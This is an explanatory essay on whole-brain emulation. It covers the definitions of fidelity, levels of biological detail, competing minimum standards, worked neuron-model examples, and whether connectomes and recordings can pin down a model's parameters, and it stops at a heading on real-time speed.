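# Whole-brain emulation before its fidelity is understood: whether it could run in real time, and what early versions would lack

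## What a whole-brain emulation is, and what fidelity means

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of an entire brain that matches the brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal processes that cause it. People outside the field usually call the idea "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has yet managed this even for a worm with about 300 neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion.

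Computers may become fast enough to simulate every neuron of a large brain before neuroscientists know what else a model of the brain must include. Someone could then run a model that has the brain's wiring but lacks much of the rest. How far it would fall short depends on what one wants from an emulation, and people in the field want different things.

### From preserved tissue to a running model

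A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. It keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane, which incoming signals raise or lower. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a thousandth of a second long, which travels along a thin fibre to the neuron's contacts with other cells, called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a tiny gap and raises the voltage of the next neuron (an excitatory synapse) or lowers it (an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, and activity changes their strength. Most neuroscientists think that memories are stored largely in these differences. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

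Making a connectome destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images into a volume and traces every neuron from one section to the next. The software sometimes splits one cell into two or merges two cells into one, and people have to find and correct these errors.

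The finished map shows mainly the wiring. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a long survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), notes that electron microscopy captures very little molecular information, such as which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse, and where the ion channels (the pores that carry current through the membrane) lie. Those molecules determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires, so modellers also need recordings from living brains. They adjust the unknown values until the model neurons fire as the recorded ones did. Where there are no recordings, they infer the values from the anatomy, which leaves many of them loosely constrained. They can then test the model against recordings they didn't use to fit it, or connect it to a virtual or robotic body and compare the movements with the animal's.

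Recordings and connectome seldom come from the same individual. A model "of" one brain is therefore usually part portrait and part composite.

### One neuron as an equation

The usual model neuron for work on this scale is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron: it has no shape, sums its inputs and fires at a threshold. One equation governs its voltage V:

τ · dV/dt = (E − V) + R · I

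E is the resting voltage, I the current arriving through the synapses, R the resistance of the membrane, and τ (tau) a time constant that sets how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. When V reaches the threshold θ, the program records a spike and resets V to its starting value. The current is a sum, I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s represents the recent spikes of one upstream neuron and each w the strength of the connection from it. The connectome determines which w's are nonzero.

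With plausible round numbers, E is −65 millivolts, θ is −50 millivolts, R is 100 megaohms, τ is 20 milliseconds, and the current is a steady 0.2 nanoamperes, so R · I is 20 millivolts. If a computer calculates V in steps of one millisecond, the first step adds 20/20 = 1 millivolt and brings V to −64. The next adds 19/20 = 0.95 millivolts, and the gains keep shrinking as the leak grows. Without a threshold, V would settle at −45. The neuron reaches the −50 threshold after 20 × ln(20/5), or about 28 milliseconds, then fires and starts again, which gives about 36 spikes a second. At 0.3 nanoamperes, it reaches the threshold in half the time and fires 72 times a second. At 0.14 nanoamperes, V levels off at −51 and the neuron never fires.

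Apart from its connections, this neuron has four parameters. Richer models divide the cell into compartments or track each type of ion channel separately. They have many more parameters, and someone has to find a value for each. In the essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the physician who led the 2025 survey, writes that a single digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of parameters, and often millions in the more detailed models.

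### Emulation and simulation

A model can match behaviour without working as a brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom draw the line formally. Describe a system by its internal state x, a rule f that turns the present state and the input u into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into an output:

x(t+1) = f(u(t), x(t)),  output(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with rules F and G, *simulates* the original if, from a matching starting state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the original if F is also the same rule as f under a one-to-one pairing of the two systems' states, so that its internal states change in the same way.

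Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and can produce new entries that pass for real ones. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely fabricate a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory trace, or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than it would take to specify the brain that wrote it, so a great many different brains could have written the same pages.

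The contrast is slightly overstated, since people fabricate childhood memories too, and a faithful emulation would have to make the same mistakes as its original. But the example correctly shows that the two kinds of model differ on questions that nobody used in building them, even though they may be impossible to tell apart on familiar ones.

Fidelity is how closely a model's activity and behaviour match those of the original brain, in both familiar and new situations. Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's outputs on several dimensions: how complex its behaviour is, how much of a personality it shows, whether it copes with unfamiliar conditions, and over what timescales it learns (seconds, days or years). A model could show complex behaviour without learning at all.

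Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model's errors should stay smaller than the brain's own noise, and its behaviour within the range that the original might have shown. An exact replay is too strict a standard because even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so that two runs with minutely different starting points drift apart. A living brain is also noisy and would not repeat itself if rewound. Their standard is sensible, but it makes fidelity harder to measure, because one must first know the range. An experimenter can estimate it for flies by giving one fly the same test a hundred times or by testing a hundred flies, but a person's reaction to a bereavement can be observed only once.

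### Levels of detail

Every definition of emulation depends heavily on the chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom adapt a scale of eleven levels from John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop. From level 4 downwards, each level includes everything in the level above it and adds something.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information and its processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
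| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, connected as is typical of the species |
| 3. Analog network population | Groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages, modulation states |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
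| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins assemble into larger units |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those units sit |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The integrate-and-fire neuron belongs to level 4. Modulation states, the lingering effects of chemicals such as dopamine on a neuron's responses, enter only at level 5, and gene expression, which cells need for some of their lasting changes, enters at level 7. Much of the biology that a network of point neurons omits therefore begins just one level deeper. The computing power required rises steeply with each deeper level.

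In an informal poll, workshop participants broadly agreed that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. These were a small group's guesses in 2007, and no experiment has settled the matter since. Fiala thought that level 4 was the least that could capture what is specific to an individual brain, but that a full account of ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses would probably take level 6 or deeper.

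### A brain, or somebody's brain

Muir (2026) reports in *How far are we from human brain simulation*, written for the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years. How ambitious this forecast is depends on what counts as success. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible criteria, and the lowest are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two. They count these as milestones but not yet emulations. Whether anyone could produce them depends mostly on microscopes, labour and storage.

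The next level is a *functional* brain emulation, which shows much of the basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep or the patterns of a waking brain. Its small-scale dynamics need only be generically correct. Typical values for each cell type might be enough, since many different brains of a species sleep and wake in similar ways.

A *species-generic* emulation must produce the full range of the species' behaviour and have its capacity to learn. It need not resemble any particular individual, so its builders could still use parameter values from many brains. They would have to include plasticity, which is activity-driven change in the strength or properties of synapses and neurons, because an emulation that cannot learn does not meet the definition.

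An *individual* emulation has to be more like one particular brain than like any other, with most of that brain's memories and skills. For an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that someone who knows the animal should be able to recognise its emulation. Borrowed values can make such an emulation inaccurate, because the strengths of the particular brain's own synapses matter, as does whatever else in it stores what it learned. The scan must preserve all of this. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* describes a framework in which achievable fidelity depends on how fine, complete and updatable the measurements are. A scan that destroys the tissue does poorly on updatability because the tissue can't be measured again.

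Sandberg and Bostrom present these criteria as a hierarchy, but a model with gaps in its biology need not meet them in order. Suppose a scan captured one woman's synapses accurately, but the model then held them constant. It might answer questions about her schooldays as she would have, and so have much of what makes an emulation individual, while lacking the ability to learn, which the generic standard requires.

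The roadmap lists three further criteria above the individual level: that the emulation can fill a human social role, that it has subjective experience, and that it continues the original person. Sandberg and Bostrom set these aside as poorly understood. The social criterion can at least be tested by asking outsiders who know the person to tell the emulation's replies from the real ones. A good enough diary-based model might also pass, which is a reason not to base a claim of emulation on conversation alone.

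### How much biology is the minimum

Another approach is to ask what a model must contain to count as an emulation at all. Zanichelli and colleagues call this threshold a *minimal brain emulation* and stress that passing it is no evidence of accuracy. The threshold is less clear than it should be about plasticity and about neuromodulation, the action of chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once.

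The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum for a brain emulation as approximately all neurons, an accurate synaptic connectome, a diversity of cell types, at least point neurons, and operation at the timescale of spikes. The list doesn't include plasticity or neuromodulation. The report also has a table of criteria that runs from pure simulation to full emulation. Its bottom row is labelled "Minimal brain emulation" and includes full plasticity, with growth and pruning of connections, and interacting neuromodulatory systems with feedback. According to the caption, however, the minimum consists of the entries in bold. The bottom row would also be a strange minimum, because it requires roughly the whole body and time steps of microseconds or less. Four of the website's five items correspond to entries one row above the bottom,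 so the website looks like the better guide to the minimum.

Schons asks for more in his Asimov Press essay for general readers. He argues that any viable emulation must include wiring that changes with activity, certain cells other than neurons, and modulatory systems such as hormones, and he adds that no existing model has all of the parts he lists. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, also by Schons, goes further in its working definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation.

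| | Minimal (Zanichelli and colleagues, website) | Viable (Schons, essay) | Biologically faithful (Schons, guide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | Required | Required | Required, and verified |
| Neuron model | At least point neurons | Accurate neural activity | Detailed, with many compartments |
| Cells other than neurons | Not listed | Certain types | Diverse types |
| Plasticity | Not listed | Required | Complete growth and pruning |
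| Modulators | Not listed | Required, hormones included | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Virtual body | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

The same man contributed to all three lists, and they need not contradict one another, since they set standards for different purposes. None of them is a finding, and Zanichelli and colleagues themselves call the choice of essential variables a "strictly empirical question". A model with no learning and no neuromodulators can count as an emulation under the shortest list.

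The editions also differ on how much of a brain counts as "whole". The report requires at least 90 percent of the neurons, while the website requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. A fruit-fly model with 127,000 of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons has about 91 percent of them, so it is whole under the report's rule but partial under the website's. In a human brain, the report's rule would allow 8.6 billion neurons to be missing, and the website's would allow 4.3 billion. The volume condition prevents the missing neurons from all being in one large region, but either rule would allow the loss of a small cluster of a few hundred thousand neurons, whatever its function.

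### Absent, frozen or averaged

A *crude emulation* has nearly all of a brain's neurons and connections but leaves out other biology that may matter. A feature can be left out in three ways. It can be absent from the model, frozen at the value it had when the brain was scanned, or averaged, meaning that the model uses a figure typical of many cells or many individuals instead of this brain's own.

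The difference shows up even in a single neuron. Suppose that a neuromodulator lowers the threshold of the neuron described above from −50 to −55 millivolts whenever the animal is alert. With a current of 0.2 nanoamperes, the real neuron fires 36 times a second when the animal is drowsy and 72 times when it is alert. If the model omits the modulator, the modelled neuron always fires 36 times a second. If the modulator is frozen at its level in a brain that was alert when scanned, the modelled neuron always fires 72 times a second, and the model has no drowsy state. If the modeller averages the threshold over equal numbers of alert and drowsy animals, the result is −52.5 millivolts, and the modelled neuron fires about 51 times a second, a rate the real neuron shows in neither state.

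The averaged version looks worse with a weaker input. At 0.12 nanoamperes, the real neuron is silent in a drowsy animal and fires about 28 times a second in an alert one. The averaged neuron levels off at −53 millivolts, half a millivolt below its threshold, and never fires. Averaging the settings does not average the behaviour, because small differences near the threshold can determine whether a neuron fires at all.

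Freezing holds values as they were when the tissue was fixed, and the chemistry of a dying or anaesthetised brain may differ from its ordinary chemistry. For synaptic strengths, though, freezing does the least damage of the three options, because it keeps what the brain had already learned and blocks only later learning, whereas averaging the strengths would erase the individual altogether.

A single model can combine all three. Schons describes a 2024 simulation in which researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain contains. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, at a resolution about a million times coarser than the width of a cell, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, roughly a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Hardly any individual connection in the model could have matched one in his brain.

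## The argument that a brain can be copied without being understood

Nobody understands how a brain produces a decision, and many advocates of whole-brain emulation think that its builders won't need to. Sandberg and Bostrom adopt this as a working hypothesis in their roadmap. They hold that a builder needs a database of the brain's small parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and can leave open why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. The argument has three premises:

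1. Some level of detail, coarser than single atoms, is enough to fix how the brain behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation.
2. Scientists can measure the parts of a particular brain at that level.
3. They can learn the rule that each kind of part follows without a theory of the whole.

If the premises hold, the conclusion follows. Write xᵢ for the state of one part and Nᵢ for all the signals that reach it from other parts. Its rule gives its next state:

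xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(xᵢ(t), Nᵢ(t))

A computer that applies every such rule at every step computes the whole brain's next state, and the program needs no explicit reference to memory or fear. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythmic firing across many neurons, which some scientists think helps bind the parts of a perception together. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, a model with the right properties will produce it, even if the programmer has never heard of it. The inference is sound, so an emulation built this way can fail only if a premise is false. This would usually mean that xᵢ or Nᵢ omits something that influences a part.

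### What the builders would still have to know

A copyist can reproduce a manuscript in a language he can't read, but he has to know how to form the letters. He also has to know that a dot above a letter is part of the text and that a similar dot in the margin is a stain.

Builders of an emulation may lack a theory of how the whole brain works, but they need to know how neurons and synapses respond and which properties of the tissue matter. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom drop only the need for a theory of the whole. They list as a separate assumption that scientists can understand the components well enough to simulate them, and they write that brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Builders need that understanding to recognise relevant data, and they need some knowledge of behaviour to test the result. People who say that a brain can be copied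 without being understood often claim more than the roadmap does.

Knowing which properties matter is the hardest requirement, because it can't be learned from a complete list of parts. A microscopist could catalogue every protein at a synapse without learning which ones a model could leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between cells), specific proteins, neuromodulators and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the features whose importance remains poorly understood.

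How much a builder must understand also depends on how detailed the model is. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that scientists understand basic mechanics well, membranes less well, and the functions of brain regions least of all. A builder who doesn't know which details matter could therefore, in principle, model the brain at a finer level, which requires less understanding but more computing.

### Whether some level of detail is enough

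Whether a model can leave out a system's finer detail depends on the system. A physicist can predict how the modes of a laser beam grow and decay from large-scale quantities alone, without tracking the vast numbers of atoms that interact with the electromagnetic field. A programmer can emulate an old computer from its logic operations and ignore the currents in its wires. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so a model that omits the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom, who use all three examples, accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no scale below which detail can be ignored.

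They think the separation might come at the synapse, so that a simple rule could replace its detailed chemistry, or between individual molecules and their concentrations. They consider it less likely that a model could treat small columns of cortical neurons as units instead of modelling each neuron. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. This counts against a separation far above the level of the single neuron, but it doesn't show how much of a neuron's inner workings a model needs.

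*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written dialogue about a plan for human emulation by 2040, presents a well-known argument that tries to work out from the speed of thought how much biological detail a model needs. The plan's author, who goes by davidad, discusses it with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the dialogue's organiser. Davidad argues that people react to things quickly, so individual neurons must respond more quickly still. Chemicals diffuse too slowly to get far in that time, except across the tiny gap at a synapse, so everything else must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, so the processing behind cognition must take place in membranes and synapses. On this reasoning, a model could omit the chemical marks on DNA, the networks that regulate genes, and the scaffolding inside cells.

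The step about diffusion is easy to check. A molecule takes roughly x²/2D to diffuse a distance x, where D measures how freely it moves. For a small molecule in brain fluid, a plausible round figure for D is 500 square micrometres a second. At that rate, the molecule would cross a 20-nanometre synaptic gap in less than a millionth of a second and a 10-micrometre cell body in about a tenth of a second, but would take about 17 minutes to travel a millimetre. Diffusing chemicals therefore can't carry a signal quickly from one side of the brain to the other.

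Slow modulators can still affect what a reply is. Suppose a modulator's level moves towards a new value with a time constant of ten minutes. During a half-second reply, it covers less than a tenth of one percent of the distance, so a modeller can treat it as fixed. But the modeller has to fix it at the right value, because the level may determine which neurons are close to firing. Over an hour, the level covers 99.8 percent of the distance, so a model has to calculate how it changes.

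The speed argument therefore supports freezing slow chemistry only when modeling quick responses, not when modeling a mood that lifts over an afternoon or a skill that improves overnight. A commenter under the dialogue objected that most of what people value in a mind takes more than five minutes, not three seconds. Such thinking may be a long series of quick electrical steps, or it may require synapses to change along the way. The commenters offered intuitions about this but no experiments.

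Davidad, who made the case for leaving things out, doesn't conclude that wiring is enough. Membranes contain many kinds of protein that turn transmitters into currents and shape the resulting spikes, and he expects at least dozens of these kinds to differ in ways that matter. He guesses there is about a 70 percent chance that they will be an obstacle. Thiergart objected that glia also influence synapses and the speed at which signals travel, so the speed argument may not exclude them. Davidad guessed there is about a 30 percent chance that glia will be an obstacle, and added that whatever they compute probably depends on their own membrane proteins too.

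### Whether anyone can measure the parts

The membrane proteins make scanning much more expensive. Davidad's plan relies on expansion microscopy, in which technicians swell the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and attach fluorescent labels to the molecules of interest. In the dialogue, he estimates the cost of scanning a human brain. A brain of about 1,400 cubic centimetres, swollen elevenfold in each direction, would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. A microscope that images 10,000 cubic micrometres a second would take about 190 trillion seconds to scan it. Finishing within ten years would require some 600,000 microscopes, which would cost about $120 billion at $200,000 each.

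He then makes the same estimate for scanning with intense X-rays from a particle accelerator, which is much faster but can distinguish few labels. If engineers can make the method ten times as fast as it was, 300 X-ray stations could finish in ten years, for about $3 billion. Both estimates are rough and leave out staff and research, but the first is forty times the second. The cheaper method would suffice if scientists could infer the proteins from the size of each synapse and the shape of each cell. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that a few hundred cell types, recognisable by shape, might capture how neurons behave. Davidad doubts it, because he thinks that much of what a brain remembers lies in the density of receptors at individual synapses, which can differ between cells of one type. Researchers could settle the matter by measuring shapes and receptors together in samples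 from every brain area, which would require the more expensive method.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and took part in the workshop behind the roadmap, has a more basic objection. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he complained that the roadmap deals almost exclusively with structure and doesn't address *system identification*, which means working out what an unknown device does from its input and output signals. A scan can show that a part exists and what it touches, but not how it transforms its inputs.

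Koene's preferred example is the work of Ted Berger, who fitted mathematical functions to the spikes entering and leaving a piece of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, aiming to replace that piece with a prosthesis. Koene would divide the whole brain into pieces small enough for this method. He agrees that builders don't need a theory of the whole brain to copy it, but he thinks they must record its activity extensively as well as map its structure. His criticism is a little harsh, since Sandberg and Bostrom do list parameter estimation among the capabilities that an emulation requires. But they don't provide a method by listing it, and a map of structure alone can't supply the parameters.

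His own remedy depends on knowing which signals matter, because identifying a component, he says, requires deciding which signals to follow. An engineer with an unknown computer chip would record high and low voltages and ignore the heat, knowing that this is right for a chip. A neuroscientist who records only spikes is assuming that the brain's other signals can also be ignored. If a slow chemical from a neighbouring region changes how the component responds, the fitted function will hold only under the conditions of the recording.

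Recording brain activity is also falling behind mapping brain structure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect scientists to map the connectomes of ever larger brains but to have only limited single-cell recordings from them for the foreseeable future. To emulate a human brain, builders would have to infer most functions from structure, using correlations established in other brains.

### Learning the rules without a theory

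Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, doubts that people can learn the rules governing the brain's parts by studying each part in isolation. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) contrasts two routes to uploading that start with a human connectome. In the one he favours, scientists work out what each circuit does and how. In the other, they measure how each neuron responds to input, connect the neurons as the connectome indicates and run the result. In most of his examples, the second route would go wrong without anyone noticing.

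One of them concerns breastfeeding. While an infant suckles, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Researchers took decades to reproduce this pattern from the properties of the cells, even though the overall pattern is easy to describe, they knew exactly what they wanted to explain, and the neurons were unusually easy to reach. A successful model from 2008 had to include chemicals that spread through the tissue without passing through synapses. The cells release these chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs.

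Timing can also make a neuron's behaviour hard to interpret. An animal that eats something new and falls ill a few hours later will avoid that food in future, but not if the illness comes within minutes or after several days. Byrnes cites evidence of two molecular processes in the insular cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a novel taste and fade after about three and eight hours, which would explain this timing. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depended only on the last few seconds couldn't make sense of the data. Some receptors also start chains of reactions that can change almost anything about a cell, including which genes it uses, over almost any period. Byrnes thinks that people learn mainly through changes at synapses, but he doesn't think a model can safely ignore lasting changes in the cell nucleus.

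Byrnes also questions whether studying the parts would save work. Advocates of copying tend to picture a few neuron types arranged into many different circuits. He suspects that there are about as many odd components as circuit functions. The thalamus, for example, contains synapses that join three neurons, with a dendrite serving as an output. He estimates that there are at most a few thousand circuit functions, because only about 20,000 genes code for proteins and those genes must also build the rest of the body.

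His most serious point is about how to know when a model is good enough. A scientist who knows what a circuit does can tell when a model of it works and how much a missing component matters. Without that knowledge, the scientist can see that the model doesn't match the data but can't tell whether the mismatch is trivial or which of a thousand omissions caused it.

One commenter proposed skipping the low-level biology. Researchers would film a mouse in a laboratory full of sensors and train an artificial neural network to make a digital mouse behave the same way. They could then train a second network to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. This might produce a convincing mouse, but it would be a simulation, not an emulation. Another commenter defended building from the bottom up. If a computer tracked every molecule in a brain, he argued, there would be little doubt about its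 accuracy, whereas a model built on theories of what each circuit does could miss something subtle. That is a fair criticism of the route Byrnes prefers, because a reverse engineer can wrongly decide that a detail is irrelevant.

Byrnes's examples are consistent with the premise that people can learn the rules without a theory of the whole, since researchers did eventually build the oxytocin model from its parts. But the examples also show that the work is slow and that the researchers were guided by the behaviour they were trying to reproduce. Recordings can partly replace this guidance, because researchers can compare a model's activity with recorded activity without a theory of what that activity is for. However, an hour of recording can't reveal a process that takes eight hours, and a model that matches the recording well may still have the wrong parameters.

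### Different circuits, the same output

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) examined how tightly a circuit's behaviour constrains its parts. They modelled a small group of neurons that drives a rhythm in the lobster's stomach. In the living animal, three sets of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, repeating about every second and a half. The model reduced the circuit to three neurons joined by seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. Each neuron came in five or six versions, which differed in their ion channels but all behaved plausibly in isolation. The team simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

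About four million, or 20 percent, produced bursts in the right order. The team then measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 lobsters. A model passed only if all 15 were within the range of the real animals, and 452,516 models did, or 2.2 percent of all the models. These included every combination of neuron versions. Six of the seven synapses ranged over all the strengths tested, from absent to overwhelming. The seventh was nearly always weak, as it is in lobsters. Even among circuits within 10 percent of one another on all 15 features, most synapses varied over their full range.

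Conversely, they found that some circuits with identical synapses produced completely different rhythms because their neurons had different ion channels. Such circuits would have the same connectome, even if it included the exact strength of every synapse. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of the same circuit, started with 100 models that had different parameters but similar output, then varied the parameters of each. Changing the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changing the neurons' own channels. Electron microscopy shows synapses better than ion channels, even though the channels matter more to the rhythm, at least in this circuit.

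Researchers disagree about whether real lobsters vary as much as the models. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own experiments and models to question whether nature builds circuits from such different parameters. The dispute matters less for emulation than for biology, because even if all lobsters were nearly alike, a modeller who had only the rhythm couldn't tell which of 452,516 circuits the lobsters had.

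The result is encouraging for someone who wants a generic lobster rhythm, because many sets of parameters will produce one. But Prinz and colleagues stress that the output depends on how the values are matched to one another, so a builder who takes each value from a different animal may get a combination that doesn't work. Reproducing a particular individual is harder, because circuits that behave alike under one condition may behave differently under another. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring the right behaviour under various neuromodulators would rule out some of the candidate parameter sets.

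The integrate-and-fire neuron shows the problem in its simplest form. Suppose that someone has recorded the 100-megaohm neuron described earlier only when the animal is alert, which lowers the neuron's threshold from −50 to −55 millivolts. A modeller who doesn't know about the modulator leaves the threshold at −50 and matches the spikes exactly by raising the resistance to 150 megaohms. With a current of 0.2 nanoamperes, both neurons fire 72 times a second. They also fire at the same moments for any other current, because the model's voltage has 1.5 times as far to climb and climbs 1.5 times as fast. No recording of spikes in an alert animal could therefore expose the error.

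When the animal becomes drowsy, the real neuron's threshold returns to −50 millivolts and its firing slows to 36 spikes a second, but the model still fires 72 times a second. If the modeller then adds the modulator's measured effect of 5 millivolts, the model fires about 46 times a second. This is still wrong, because the model's resistance still compensates for the modulator's earlier omission. With a weaker current of 0.14 nanoamperes, the drowsy animal's neuron is silent, while the corrected model fires 16 times a second. A voltage recording would have shown the mistake immediately, since the model's voltage swings are 50% larger than the real neuron's.

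### How far a connectome narrows the choice

A connectome removes much of this freedom. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studies how much, using pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network represents the brain. The student network has the same connections but different values for the biophysical properties of its neurons and synapses. Training adjusts those values until the student reproduces the teacher's activity. The researchers then test whether the student also predicts teacher activity that it wasn't trained on.

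They found that the connectome is often not enough to determine a network's activity, because students with the correct wiring could perform the teacher's task with different internal activity. When they also trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, this ambiguity could disappear, and the student then predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons. In a talk about the work, Beiran explained that researchers can also use the theory to choose which neurons to record first, and that the range of possible solutions differs in kind when the wiring is known.

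A network of 1,000 neurons has a million possible connections. If a modeller knows which of these exist and how strong they are, the only unknowns left are each neuron's own parameters. With four parameters per neuron, that leaves 4,000 unknowns. Recording a neuron also provides some information about the neurons that drive it.

This is the most encouraging result in the literature for people who want to build from a map and limited recordings. Its one large limitation is that the teacher and student use the same kind of equation, so training only has to find the right values. When the teacher is a real brain, it may contain processes for which the student has no equation. More recordings might reveal that something is missing, but training on them might also compensate for the missing process, as the resistance did above.

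Researchers can also estimate missing values if they know what a circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, gave a model the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathways and set the unknown properties of its neurons and synapses by training it to detect motion. The trained model predicted the activity of individual neurons. This is a success for connectomes, but it relied on knowing what the circuit was supposed to compute, which nobody could specify for most of the human brain.

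### Building without knowing the required detail

Builders who don't know how much detail an emulation needs could include more than enough. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to need finer detail than later ones for this reason. Once a detailed emulation works, its builders can remove one feature after another and see what changes. This approach requires the least understanding, but it still requires measurement. Every added ion channel needs a density and every added reaction needs a rate. If many of these values are guesses, a very detailed model may be no more faithful than a simple one.

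Requiring real-time speed weakens the argument that a brain can be copied without being understood. Suppose a computer can just run a brain of point neurons in real time, and a finer model needs a thousand times as much computing. Simulating one second then takes about 17 minutes, and simulating one day takes 2.7 years. Builders would add much of the finer detail to reproduce learning, mood and other processes that show only over hours or days, and these would take the longest to simulate. They could instead study small pieces of tissue in full detail, derive simpler rules from them and put those rules into the fast model, but they would need to know which details the rules can omit. If they insist on real time before they know this, the available hardware will determine the level of detail, and they will have no particular reason to think it is sufficient.

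An easier alternative is to start with a simple model and tune it until its behaviour looks right. This suits real-time models because a fast model allows many attempts. But many wrong models also produce behaviour that looks right. A participant in the davidad dialogue worried about "endless parameter-fiddling", in which researchers would mistake bad models for good ones because they fit well, and would not know what to investigate next. The risk is greater when a model has more parameters and its builders test it under fewer conditions. It is especially high in a crude emulation, because tuning can compensate for each omitted feature by changing other parameters.

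Biological constraints help somewhat in choosing between models that fit the data. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, by Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, compared standard artificial networks with networks that respect more of the cortex's biology. The more biological networks better predicted what would happen under new conditions, when experimenters use light to switch neurons on or off. Intervening in a brain can therefore expose differences between models that passive recording does not. Zanichelli and colleagues call for such experiments because passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters.

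That leaves trial and error, in which researchers build a model, find where it fails, decide what was missing and build again. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with abundant detail in small animals. Researchers would collect structural, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies, and use them to find out which biological factors a faithful model needs. Davidad suggests practising on organoids, small clusters of human neurons grown in a dish. A laboratory can record all the neurons in a thin organoid while it is alive, then slice and scan it, and test whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recording. As another participant pointed out, an organoid has no behaviour to check. With a worm, researchers could at least test whether the emulation remembers where the animal had learned to find food.

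Sandberg's own proposal avoids living tissue. Researchers would take an artificial network whose computation they know, convert it into realistic model neurons folded into a three-dimensional shape, generate fake scans of it, and see whether their methods recover the original network. This test can reveal errors in the reconstruction method, but not a biological process that nobody thought to include in the fake brain.

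When a real attempt at emulation fails, the cause may be a programming error, a bad scan, a bad recording or an unknown process, and researchers would naturally check for the unknown process last. Participants in the dialogue expected AI to speed up most of these checks, but thought working out what is missing would be one of the hardest steps to automate. Thiergart thought that some lessons from small nervous systems would apply to large ones, but that a large brain may depend on processes that appear only in the whole.

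Trial and error is also harder when the goal is to copy a particular person. If builders fail to label a molecule in one fly, they can label it in the next. With a particular person, they can rerun the model with different rules, but the brain is gone, so they can't go back and label a molecule they missed.

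## Whether computers can run a whole brain in real time

Researchers measure the speed of a brain model by its real-time factor, which is the computing time divided by the brain time simulated. A factor of 1 is real time. At a factor of 10, the computer needs ten seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. The factor depends on the machine, how much biological detail the model includes and how often its neurons fire.

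### What sets the speed

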